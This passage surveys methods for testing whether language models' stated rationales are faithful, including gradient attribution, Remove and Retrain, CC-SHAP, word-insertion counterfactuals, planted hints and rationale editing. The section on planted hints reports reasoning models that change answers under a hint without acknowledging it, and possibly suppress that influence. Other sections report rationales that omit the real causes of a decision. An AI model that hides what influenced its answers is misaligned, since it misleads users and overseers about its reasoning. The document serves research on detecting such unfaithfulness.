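Random noise damages every word of the input, so the noise test cannot show which words a label or a rationale depends on. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore proposed a second test, called feature importance agreement. If the processes that produce the label and the rationale are connected, the same input words should matter for both. To run the test, they needed a score for how much each word matters and evidence that the scores were right.

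### Scoring words by gradient

At each step of its output, T5 gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Let l be the logit of the token that T5 produced and x(i) the embedding of input token i. The gradient of l with respect to x(i) has one entry for each of the 768 numbers in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which l changes when that number changes slightly. Gradient attribution reduces the gradient to a single score with a function f:

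a(i; l) = f(∂l / ∂x(i))

Wiegreffe and colleagues tried two choices of f. One sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries (the L1 norm), and the other sums the entries with their signs. For a gradient of (0.5, −0.4, −0.1), the L1 norm is 1 and the signed sum is 0, even though the token affects the logit. The L1 norm worked better in their experiments, possibly because it avoids this cancellation.

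An output of several tokens has several logits, so an input token's total score is a sum over them. Because the joint model writes a label and then a rationale, the sum splits into two parts:

a(i) = [sum of a(i; l) over the label's tokens] + [sum of a(i; l) over the rationale's tokens]

Every input token therefore has a label score and a rationale score. In the hamburger item, the label scores are high for the answer choice "have fun". The rationale scores are spread more evenly, with peaks on relevant entities and on verbs such as "trying", which the rationale repeats. The label and the rationale depend on noticeably different words in this example, although T5 passed the test overall.

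### Remove and Retrain

Deleting the top-scoring words and seeing whether the model does worse is an obvious way to check the scores, but a model trained on text without gaps may do worse just because the input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image classifiers. They replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph with a constant value. An existing classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%.

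Their method, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new model on the damaged data:

1. Score every part of every training and test input.
2. Mask the top-scoring share of each input, such as 10%.
3. Train a new model on the masked training set and measure its accuracy on the masked test set.
4. Do the same with a random 10% masked, and compare.

If accuracy drops more than it does with random masking, the scores identified informative parts of the input. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, so that the uninformative features were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

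Gradients and two other basic attribution methods did no better than random masking on photographs, so Wiegreffe and colleagues had good reason to test gradients on text before relying on them. They masked the 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens with the highest gradient scores in each input. Inputs average about 14 tokens in CoS-E v1.0 and 20 in e-SNLI, so 10% is one or two tokens and 30% is four to six. The gradients passed this check on text, because compared with random masking, masking by label score lowered label accuracy more and masking by rationale score lowered rationale quality more.

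They also tried multiplying each gradient by the input embedding, which did about as well on CoS-E v1.0. Yet the two methods shared on average only 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 10%, 20% and 30%. The methods therefore scored about equally well on ROAR even though they picked out mostly different tokens as important.

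### Crossing over

For the test itself, Wiegreffe and colleagues used the same masking but looked at the other output:

| Masked words | To validate the scores, measure | To test agreement, measure |
|---|---|---|
| Most important for the label | Label accuracy | Rationale quality |
| Most important for the rationale | Rationale quality | Label accuracy |

On CoS-E v1.0, masking the words that mattered for the rationale lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the words that mattered for the label. Masking the words that mattered for the label also damaged the rationales more than random masking did. Results on e-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11 were similar. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that labels and rationales were associated on all three datasets.

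The effect on rationales is harder to interpret than the effect on labels. As in the noise test, rationale quality can fall to a minimum and then recover, so a lower score means more damage before the minimum and less damage after it. Wiegreffe and colleagues reversed their criterion accordingly, but it yields no prediction when one curve has passed its minimum and the other hasn't. The minimum is also hard to locate with only three levels of masking.

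Another problem is that the rationale quality score also falls when a rationale supports a wrong label. Masking the words most important to the label makes wrong labels more common, so the score can fall even if those words affect the rationale only through the explicit link from label to rationale. The other half of the experiment avoids this problem because it masks the words important to the rationale and measures label accuracy, so it is better evidence of an implicit link.

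### An easy rule to pass

Wiegreffe and colleagues count the test as passed if at least one of the two directions is "notably different from random". They don't define "notably", so the complaint about loose thresholds applies here too. Two directions and three masking levels give six comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of looking different by luck, at least one would do so 26% of the time.

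Random masking is also a weak baseline. In the hamburger question, it often hides "a", "are" or "to", whereas a reasonable attribution method picks out words like "hamburger" and "friends". Two unconnected networks, one for labels and one for rationales, would therefore pass the test, because both depend on words like these.

Hooker and colleagues included a stricter control for images, a filter that marks visible edges without using the model. The equivalent for text might be to mask random content words, or the rarest words in each question. If masking the label's top-scoring words damaged the rationale no more than masking these did, the result would show only that both outputs depend on content words. As in the noise test, it would help to compare the joint model with a separate label-only model and rationale-only model. The joint model should show a clearly stronger effect than that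 pair.

Retraining also has a drawback because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained model is not the one that produced the scores. Suppose T5 relied on the word "hamburger" to choose "have fun". A new model trained without that word could learn to use "friends" instead and do just as well, so the test would not detect the original model's reliance on "hamburger". ROAR therefore partly measures how much information remains in the data, regardless of what the original model used.

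*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that masks containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than informative ones. In its example, each item is two random bits, and the gold label is the first bit. An informative mask hides the bit that the attribution method marks as important for the model, which is the first bit half the time and the second bit otherwise. A fixed mask hides the first bit whatever the model does. A retrained classifier could still reach 75% accuracy with the informative masks but only 50% with the fixed ones. The fixed masks get the better score because ROAR counts a larger drop in accuracy as better.

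They found the same problem with real images. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, but a common type of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the masked area also had a large effect. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71.0% after masking a random half of the pixels, but 28.2% after masking one random rectangle of the same total size. Text can't be blurred the way images can, but the proof applies to any kind of input. In the T5 test, a mask that hides the words most informative about the gold label could damage both outputs whether or not T5 relied on those words.

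### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank designed CC-SHAP to directly compare the input words that matter for the label with those that matter for the rationale, without retraining a model or scoring the quality of rationales. It keeps the label and rationale that the model produced and uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributed to them. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among cooperating players.

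In this case, the players are the N input tokens. The payout val(S) is the probability that the model gives to an output token when it can see only the input tokens in the set S and the rest are masked. A token's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when the token is added, over every order in which the tokens could be added:

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

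The sum covers every set S that does not contain token j. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.2 when both "hamburger" and "friends" are masked, 0.3 when only "hamburger" is visible, 0.5 when only "friends" is visible, and 0.8 when both are visible. Adding "hamburger" raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. Adding "friends" raises the probability by 0.3 or 0.5, so its value is 0.4.

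The two Shapley values sum to 0.6, the whole increase from 0.2 to 0.8. This property is called efficiency. Tokens that contribute equally also get equal values (symmetry), tokens that never change the output get zero, and the values for a combined payout are the sums of the values for the separate payouts (additivity). According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has all four properties.

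An input of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of 41 (twice the number of tokens plus one). Masking words without retraining also brings back the problem ROAR was designed to avoid. The model may react to how unusual an input with many gaps is, as well as to the loss of the words.

CC-SHAP then takes four steps:

1. For each output token t, calculate the Shapley value φ(j, t) of every input token j.
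2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token. The resulting contribution ratio r(j, t) lies between −1 and 1, and is negative if the word made the output token less likely.
3. Average the ratios over all the tokens in the label to get one contribution per input word, c(j). Do the same for the rationale to get a second set, d(j).
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two sets:

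CC-SHAP = Σ c(j)·d(j) / (√Σ c(j)² · √Σ d(j)²)

Suppose three input words contribute (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to the label and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to the rationale. The numerator is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43, the denominator is √0.46 × √0.42 = 0.44, and the score is 0.98. If the contributions to the rationale are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) instead, the numerator is 0.19, the denominator is 0.50, and the score is 0.38, which still isn't close to zero even though the order of importance is reversed. The score can be negative only if some words make one output more likely and the other less likely.

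### Results for language models

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with other tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 items per task. The tasks were e-SNLI, three reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, and a test of common sense. The table shows the average over the five tasks for rationales written after the answer.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | −0.09 | 0.06 |
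| Llama 2, 13B | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Mistral, 7B | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Falcon, 7B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon, 40B | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The eleventh model, GPT-2, has no chat version and averaged −0.01. Chat versions scored higher than base versions in 22 of the 25 comparisons. For reasoning written before the answer, they scored higher in 17 of 25, and the Falcon models had no clear pattern. Size made no consistent difference. The larger Llama chat model scored higher than the smaller one, but the reverse was true of Falcon. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither detect nor rule out a relationship with size.

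All the scores were low. Across the 11 models, five tasks and two kinds of rationale, the task averages ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, so even the highest was below the 0.38 for the reversed contributions in the example above. The highest score was for GPT-2's step-by-step reasoning on the common-sense test, where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%. A model can evidently use the same words for its answer and its reasoning and still answer no better than chance.

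CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per item, which is one reason for the small samples. It also requires output probabilities for many masked versions of each input, and companies often don't provide these for their commercial models. Its scores varied little when Parcalabescu and Frank ran it three times on seven models. They explain that the input contributions stay almost the same even when the model writes a different rationale each time. This stability is an advantage, but it is also a concern, because if two rationales with different content get nearly the same score, a tester learns little about either one from it.

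### Models that see images

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to four models of about 7 billion parameters that take both images and text. On multiple-choice questions about which caption fits an image, three of the models mostly had negative scores, lower than those of many text-only models. The newest model, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive scores. On open-ended questions, mPLUG-Owl3 and two of the others had positive scores.

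The likely cause is that the models rely more on images when explaining their answers than when answering. When they answered, text made up at least 85% of the total contribution. When they explained their answers, the image's share was 1 to 30 percentage points larger, and the increase was greater for step-by-step reasoning than for reasons given afterwards. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that hardly used the image to answer would use it to explain a decision it had already made.

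A low CC-SHAP score could mean that the model guessed from the wording of the captions and then found details in the image to justify its guess, which a sanity check should detect. But the explanation could also be faithful and still depend more on the image than the prediction does, because describing a scene may take more visual detail than choosing between two captions.

### Does a faithful rationale have to use the same words?

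Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a rationale can be faithful only if the input words contribute similarly to the rationale and the answer. This is too strict, because a rationale has to be a sentence, which requires words that aren't necessary for deciding the label. In one e-SNLI item, for example, an adult holding a stick is described as empty-handed, and the contradiction is between "stick" and "empty-handed". Replacing "adult" with "child" in both sentences of the item would not change the label, but a rationale such as "an adult holding a stick is not empty-handed" has to include "adult" to name the person.

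Suppose "adult", "stick" and "empty-handed" contribute (0, 0.5, 0.5) to the label and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to this rationale. CC-SHAP is then 0.73, even though the rationale gives the correct reason. The absurd rationale "a stick is empty-handed" might have contributions of (0, 0.5, 0.5) and get a perfect score, because CC-SHAP depends on how much each word contributes and not on what the rationale says about those words.

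A rationale that copies the whole input can wrongly pass the word-insertion test, and it also scores high here. If each copied word depended only on the matching input word, every input word would contribute equally to the rationale. For a three-word input whose words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the label, the copy would score 0.85.

The averaging step adds to the problem because every token of the rationale counts equally. A word like "is" depends mostly on grammar and the text just before it, and very little on the question. Dividing by the total contribution makes that small dependence count as much as the larger dependence of a word like "stick". Parcalabescu and Frank correct for this only in the rare cases where a token depends on almost nothing in the input. Giving more weight to rationale tokens that depend strongly on the input would reduce the effect.

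It is easier to defend a weaker condition, that the words that matter most for the label should also matter for the rationale, which may depend on other words too. The rationale about the adult would meet this condition. Even this condition has exceptions, because a model could truthfully state that it picked the most familiar answer choice, and that rationale might depend on hardly any of the words in the question.

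### Newer uses

Researchers have since used CC-SHAP on newer models and for other purposes. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapted it to models that classify emails as phishing or legitimate and explain why. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, used it to study quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They tested six models on e-SNLI, on a set of health claims called HealthFC, and on the common-sense questions in ECQA. The models reasoned step by step before answering. The scores at full precision were:

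| Model | e-SNLI | HealthFC | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.843 | 0.772 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.819 | 0.804 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.835 | 0.808 | 0.553 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.876 | 0.826 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.742 | 0.745 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.741 | 0.409 | 0.895 |

Quantization lowered the scores by 0.05 on average, but sometimes by much more. One 4-bit version of the 70B Llama model fell from 0.741 to 0.278 on e-SNLI. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to give more faithful explanations. The CC-SHAP scores support this for Qwen2.5, especially on ECQA, but the larger Llama model scored no higher than the smaller one on any of the three datasets.

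These scores are also far higher than those in the 2024 comparison, where no model averaged more than 0.18 on e-SNLI. Every model here scored above 0.7. Newer models may be more consistent, but details of the method can also change the scores greatly. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the smaller Llama model in the table, on ECQA. The average cosine similarity between contributions to the answer and to the explanation was 0.08 with one attribution method and 0.02 with another, compared with 0.946 in the table. They asked for explanations after the answer and didn't use Shapley values, so the results aren't directly comparable. A score from one set-up therefore has no clear meaning in another, and no fixed value can serve as a pass mark.

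Admoni and colleagues chose attribution methods faster than CC-SHAP because they wanted to study about 85,000 answers with five explanations each. CC-SHAP takes four minutes per item, so processing even one explanation per answer would take 236 days. The researchers used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for 500 randomly masked versions of the input, and layer integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

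Comparing several explanations of the same answer partly deals with the objection about fluent writing, since all five are fluent text about the same question. The cosine score barely distinguished them. On ECQA, Llama 3.1 8B's least consistent explanation averaged 0.077 and its most consistent 0.087. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of importance:

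ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D(j)² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and D(j) is the difference between word j's two ranks. In the earlier three-word example, the contributions that scored 0.98 have a rank correlation of 1, and those that scored 0.38 have one of −1. On the real explanations, the averages ranged from 0.05 for the least consistent to 0.32 for the most consistent. But a wider gap doesn't prove that a measure is more accurate, because the highest and lowest of five noisy scores will always differ, and by more if the measure is noisier. Repeating the attribution for a single explanation would show how much of the gap is noise.

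On both measures, scores for right and wrong answers differed by at most about 0.01, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to tests that reward correct answers doesn't apply here.

Admoni and colleagues also trained models to prefer their more consistent explanations. With LIME, the average rank correlation on ECQA rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and label accuracy hardly changed. The gains mostly disappeared when they measured consistency with a different attribution method. By contrast, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) used FaithMATE, the framework from Sun's thesis, to train models on other measures of faithfulness and found that their CC-SHAP scores generally rose too. But even the more effective of its two training methods improved scores by an average of only 0.020 across all the measures.

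The choice of attribution method may matter most in these tests. When LIME and layer integrated gradients ranked the same five explanations for each of 10,880 ECQA questions, they picked the same explanation as most consistent about 20% of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. Two random rankings of five would agree as much, though Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate. A tester who rejects a rationale because of one method's scores should therefore check whether another method gives the same result.

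## Testing by editing the input, the rationale or the hidden states

Attribution methods estimate how much each word matters, and different methods often give different estimates. A tester can instead edit the input, the rationale or the hidden states and see how the model's output changes. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a network computes for each token at each layer.

| What the tester edits | What the test can show | Order it suits |
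|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the rationale mentions something that changed the label | Either |
| Rationale | Whether the label depends on the rationale | Rationale first |
| Hidden states | Whether the label and the rationale depend on the same internal states | Either |

### Inserting words that change the label

In the counterfactual test from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues insert words into an input until the model's label changes. The rationale for the new label fails if it doesn't mention any of the inserted words. In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair neutral, with the rationale "Not all men are tall." After "blue" was inserted before "suit" in the hypothesis, the label changed to contradiction, but the new rationale, "A man is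 not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and record its label.
2. Choose a different label, and have a second model, the editor, propose words that might produce it. The editor is a copy of T5-Base that learned to fill gaps of one to three tokens in a text, given the label.
3. Try four candidate insertions at each of four random positions.
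4. Whenever the label changes, search the new rationale for the inserted words.

Atanasova and colleagues also tried random insertions, with an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. They tested models built from T5-Base, and the highest failure rates were for a pipeline on CoS-E:

| Insertions | Items whose label changed | Of those, rationales without the inserted words | Items that failed |
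|---|---|---|---|
| From the editor | 53.83% | 86.17% | 46.38% |
| From the editor or random | 67.45% | 87.54% | 59.04% |

An item fails if even one insertion produces a bad rationale, so the last column depends on how many insertions the tester tries. If each insertion had an independent 5% chance of causing a failure, 16 insertions would cause at least one failure in 56% of items. The 59.04% is therefore not the share of the model's rationales that were unfaithful, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading it as an overall estimate.

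In the last column, an item also counts as a success if no insertion changes its label, although the test then reveals nothing about the rationale. When Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) ran the test on newer chat models in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, no insertion changed the label on 10% to 70% of items. The middle column is less affected by both problems because it covers only items whose label changed.

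### Does the rationale have to mention the inserted word?

An inserted word might change the label indirectly, by making the model focus on another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the rationale should still mention the word, since inserting it changed the label. They also expect such cases to be rare with insertions, but they didn't test this.

Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study of 75 models gives a possible example of this. The input to Qwen2.5-72B described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building. The model gave a 99.8% probability that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors, and its stated reason was that he was sweeping the ground. Siegel and colleagues call this rationale unfaithful because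 it doesn't indicate that "greyish" had such a large effect.

The sweeping was also in the original text, where it didn't lead to this label, so it cannot explain why the label changed. But the model read the edited text in a fresh context, so it had to explain only the new label, not the change. That label may still have depended on the sweeping, with "greyish" adding just enough to change the result. A failure shows that the rationale omits something that made a difference, which is a serious flaw if a user wants to know what would change the decision. It doesn't show that the model made up the reason it gave.

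Passing is also weak evidence, because the test only checks whether the inserted word appears in the rationale. In another of their 2024 examples, Siegel and colleagues inserted "joyous" before "horses" in a text about a carriage, and Llama 2 wrote that the horses are joyous, "so they are not scrawny". This rationale passes and may even be faithful, although it is a bad argument. A rationale that mentioned the joyous horses but gave some other reason would also pass. One that used a synonym would fail a simple text search, though Atanasova and colleagues found no such cases when they checked 800 items by hand.

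### Using probabilities instead of label changes

The original test treats a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% as important if it changes the top label, and a shift from 1% to 49% as unimportant if it doesn't. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the size of the shift. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each label before and after the insertion, the shift is the total variation distance:

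TVD = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

With two labels, the first shift is 0.02 and the second is 0.48. The correlational counterfactual test measures the correlation, across many insertions, between the total variation distance (TVD) and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. A model that copies the whole input into its rationale gets no credit, because it mentions harmless words as often as important ones.

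The two scores can rank datasets in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered before giving its rationale, the rationales omitted the decisive word in 29.3% of cases on e-SNLI and 24.1% on the common-sense questions in ECQA, so ECQA looks slightly better. But the correlation was 0.411 on e-SNLI and only 0.083 on ECQA, where the rationales repeated most of the question.

The correlational test works whether the model gives its answer or its rationale first, and neither order gave consistently higher correlations. For all three sizes of Llama 2, the correlation was higher with the answer first on e-SNLI and with the rationale first on ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense.

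In their later study, Siegel and colleagues avoided the need for label probabilities by recording only whether the label changed, and this version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation. To see why it depends so heavily on how often the insertions change the label, let t be the share of label-changing words that the rationales mention, f the share of harmless words they mention, and k the ratio of label-changing to harmless insertions. The correlation is then

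√k · (t − f) / √[(k·t + f) · (k·(1 − t) + 1 − f)]

Suppose a model's rationales mention 60% of the inserted words that change the label (t) and 20% of those that don't (f). If half the insertions change the label, the correlation is 0.41. If only 5% do, it falls to 0.21, even though the rationales are equally informative. Siegel and colleagues propose a third score, F-AUROC, which depends only on t and f. For a single prompt it is (1 + t − f) / 2, which is 0.70 in both cases here and would be 0.5 if mentions carried no information. Because longer rationales will mention more words of both kinds, the score can also combine several prompts that ask for different lengths. It is then the area under the curve through their (f, t) points.

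Within each family, larger models did better on all these scores. Their rationales may still be unreliable, since the "greyish" example came from one of the largest models tested.

### Teaching a model to pass, and letting it make the edits

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, ran the word-insertion test on four chat models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. When an insertion changed the label, 54.81% of the rationales written after the answer omitted the inserted word. They then showed each model the five input words that had received the most attention when it answered, and asked it to revise its rationale. After three rounds, the share fell to 36.02%.

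Some of this gain comes from telling the model what to mention. An inserted word that changed the label will often be among the five listed words, and a rationale passes the test if it mentions that word. Following the list could still make a rationale more faithful, because the list comes from the model's own computation. A tester would also have to check how often the revised rationales mention insertions that did not change the label, since the failure rate could fall either because the rationales select words better or because they are longer.

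In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models label a film review or a sentence pair, make the smallest edit they expected to change their own label, and then label the edited text. Across ten models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

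An edit can succeed even if it reveals little about the model's own decision process, because replacing "awful" with "excellent" in a review will change almost any competent classifier's label. Failed edits are more informative. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models name the key evidence for their label before editing it, the edits matched human-highlighted evidence better but changed the label less often, so the evidence the models named mattered less to their own predictions.

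### Planting a hint

A test that inserts a hint pointing to a particular answer is easier to interpret than one that inserts a random adjective. The adjective would be an odd thing to mention as a reason, but a reader would want to know if the hint had influenced the model. The tester asks a question with and without the hint, selects the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

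Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions, of which 198 were graduate-level science questions. The test used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern, and information the model should not have. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained a hint.

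Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases. Chen, Benton and colleagues had used the same six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The newer results show that low rates are not inevitable, but even the best model omitted a decisive hint about one time in ten.

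How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for a user's suggestion (53.9%). Young found that model family and training method predicted acknowledgment better than size. These influences are hard to separate with nine families among 12 models, but the result contrasts with the clear effect of size in the word-insertion test.

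These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. A model's output might mention that the user prefers B but justify B on other grounds, without stating that the hint had any influence. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's suggestion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, hardly better than chance. Comparisons between models are therefore safer when the same classifier judged all of them, and small differences mean little.

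The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. When a commercial model hides its reasoning text, an outside tester can't tell whether that text acknowledged the hint.

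A changed answer may also have nothing to do with the hint. If a model is unsure between four options, a second run can give a different answer by chance, sometimes the hinted one. A tester can estimate how often this happens by repeating each question without a hint. The objection about indirect effects also applies here, since a hint toward B might lead a model to look for an argument for B and find a good one. Even then, a rationale that left out the hint would mislead a reader about how the model came to consider B.

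### Editing the rationale

Input edits show whether a rationale mentions what mattered. They don't show whether the rationale itself affected the answer. When the rationale comes first, a tester can change it and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in four ways:

| Edit | What happens to the rationale | Answer expected if it depends on the rationale's content |
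|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The tester cuts it off after some step and asks for the answer | Changes |
| Added mistake | One step becomes wrong, and the model continues from there | Changes |
| Paraphrase | The wording changes but the meaning stays the same | Stays the same |
| Filler text | Meaningless tokens, such as dots, replace it | Changes |

The paraphrase test checks whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss. The filler test checks whether length alone improves the answer, which it could do because each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers.

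Truncation can also produce a score for each step. *LIFT* (2025) defines it as follows, where a is the answer, q the question and r(1) to r(n) the steps of the rationale:

s(i) = log p(a | q, r(1), …, r(n)) − log p(a | q, r(1), …, r(i − 1))

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the whole rationale. If its probability was only 0.3 after the first two steps, the score for step 3 is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10, so the answer depends on what comes from step 3 onward. If it was already 0.88, the score is about 0.02, and the rest of the rationale hardly affects the answer. *LIFT* uses truncation to check its other measures because truncation doesn't add unnatural text, as inserting a mistake can. Truncation is still unusual for the model, though, because it has to answer earlier than it normally would.

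If editing the rationale changes the answer, the model was not ignoring the rationale. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used this test and found that models relied more on their reasoning when they first broke the question into smaller ones. Their answers changed much more often after an edit than with ordinary chains of thought.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous. A model that has memorised 7 × 8 = 56 will probably answer 56 whether the rationale before it is correct, cut short or wrong. It doesn't need the rationale, which could still describe how it got the answer. A model might also detect the inserted mistake and ignore it, or the edit might be too weak to matter, as Le and colleagues found for more than half the edits in existing datasets.

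Lanham and colleagues found signs of this problem. Answers depended most on the reasoning in AQuA and LogiQA, two tasks that the models had limited ability to do without it. This dependence also varied with model size, which supports the same explanation. That explanation is probably incomplete, though. If models relied on reasoning exactly where they needed it, their answers would depend on it most in the tasks where it raised accuracy most, but dependence and accuracy gain were not strongly correlated across tasks.

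Before editing a rationale, a tester can ask the model the same question without one. If the model gives the same answer as it did with the original rationale, an unchanged answer after an edit reveals little. If the answers differ, the rationale contributed something, and an unchanged answer after a serious edit is more suspicious. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead keeps only items with a correct final answer before corrupting individual steps. This prevents failures at the task from affecting the results, but it probably also raises the share of easy questions that the model could answer without a rationale.

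A more demanding test edits the rationale to support a different label and checks whether the model switches to that label. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored rationales with two faithfulness measures, one based on such an edit. They found that the measures can disagree substantially about which rationales are most faithful.

### Driving models that write their reasons first

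Some experimental driving systems describe the scene and state a decision in words before they predict a path for the car, which serves as the label. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether the path depends on the words. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 real driving situations. Each has camera images, text data about the vehicle's current motion, recent positions and route, and the path a human driver took. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each situation from recorded facts about the scene and the driver's path.

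They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with different parts of this information missing. The table gives two scores out of 100 for three-second paths. The open-loop score measures how closely the model's path matches the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows the model's plan.

| Training version | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
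|---|---|---|
| Images, all text data, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| With reasoning, without recent positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| With reasoning, without any vehicle or route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made no noticeable difference, while removing the vehicle and route data lowered the open-loop score by 38 points. The third row suggests that this is because continuing the car's recent motion is enough to score well on this benchmark, since a model with no view of the road did as well as one with it. A second model, LLaVA-1.6, gave similar results. Further training that rewarded accurate paths didn't make reasoning more useful either.

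These results show that a model can learn to plan well without reasoning, but the version without reasoning was trained separately, so they don't show that the full model ignored its reasoning. Song and colleagues tested this more directly by editing the full model's reasoning. They replaced its stated driving decision with an incompatible one from another situation and let the model go on to produce the path. Its scores were 92.39 and 92.17, almost the same as before. If the path had followed the false decision, the scores should have fallen sharply. The path could still have depended on the rest of the reasoning, including the description of the scene, which the edit left intact.

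Song and colleagues also edited the input by mirroring the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift from the left became a drift from the right. The model's planned path reversed direction, but in every case they inspected, its reasoning still supported the correct turn, based on the images. This is stronger evidence than the scores because a single edit changed the path but not the reasoning, so the two must depend on different inputs. GPT-4o, which they tested without training it on driving, also described a scene correctly while its path followed falsified motion data.

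Song and colleagues support their conclusion with attention weights, which indicate how much a network draws on each earlier token. In the final layer, the path tokens directed 27% of their attention to the vehicle and route data, 19% to the reasoning and less than 2% to the images. The 19% share is not small, though they describe reasoning and planning as almost entirely disconnected. Attention to a text also doesn't establish that its content affects the output, so the edits are better evidence than these percentages.

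Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, injected whole rationales that contradicted one another. In their test scene, a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate hard, turn left, and turn right. A model that used its reasoning should have produced five clearly different paths. They repeated the test with the images, the car's motion history, or both hidden:

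| Images | Motion history | Effect on OpenREAD's path | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | None | None |
| Visible | Hidden | None | None |
| Hidden | Visible | Some | None |
| Hidden | Hidden | Clear | None |

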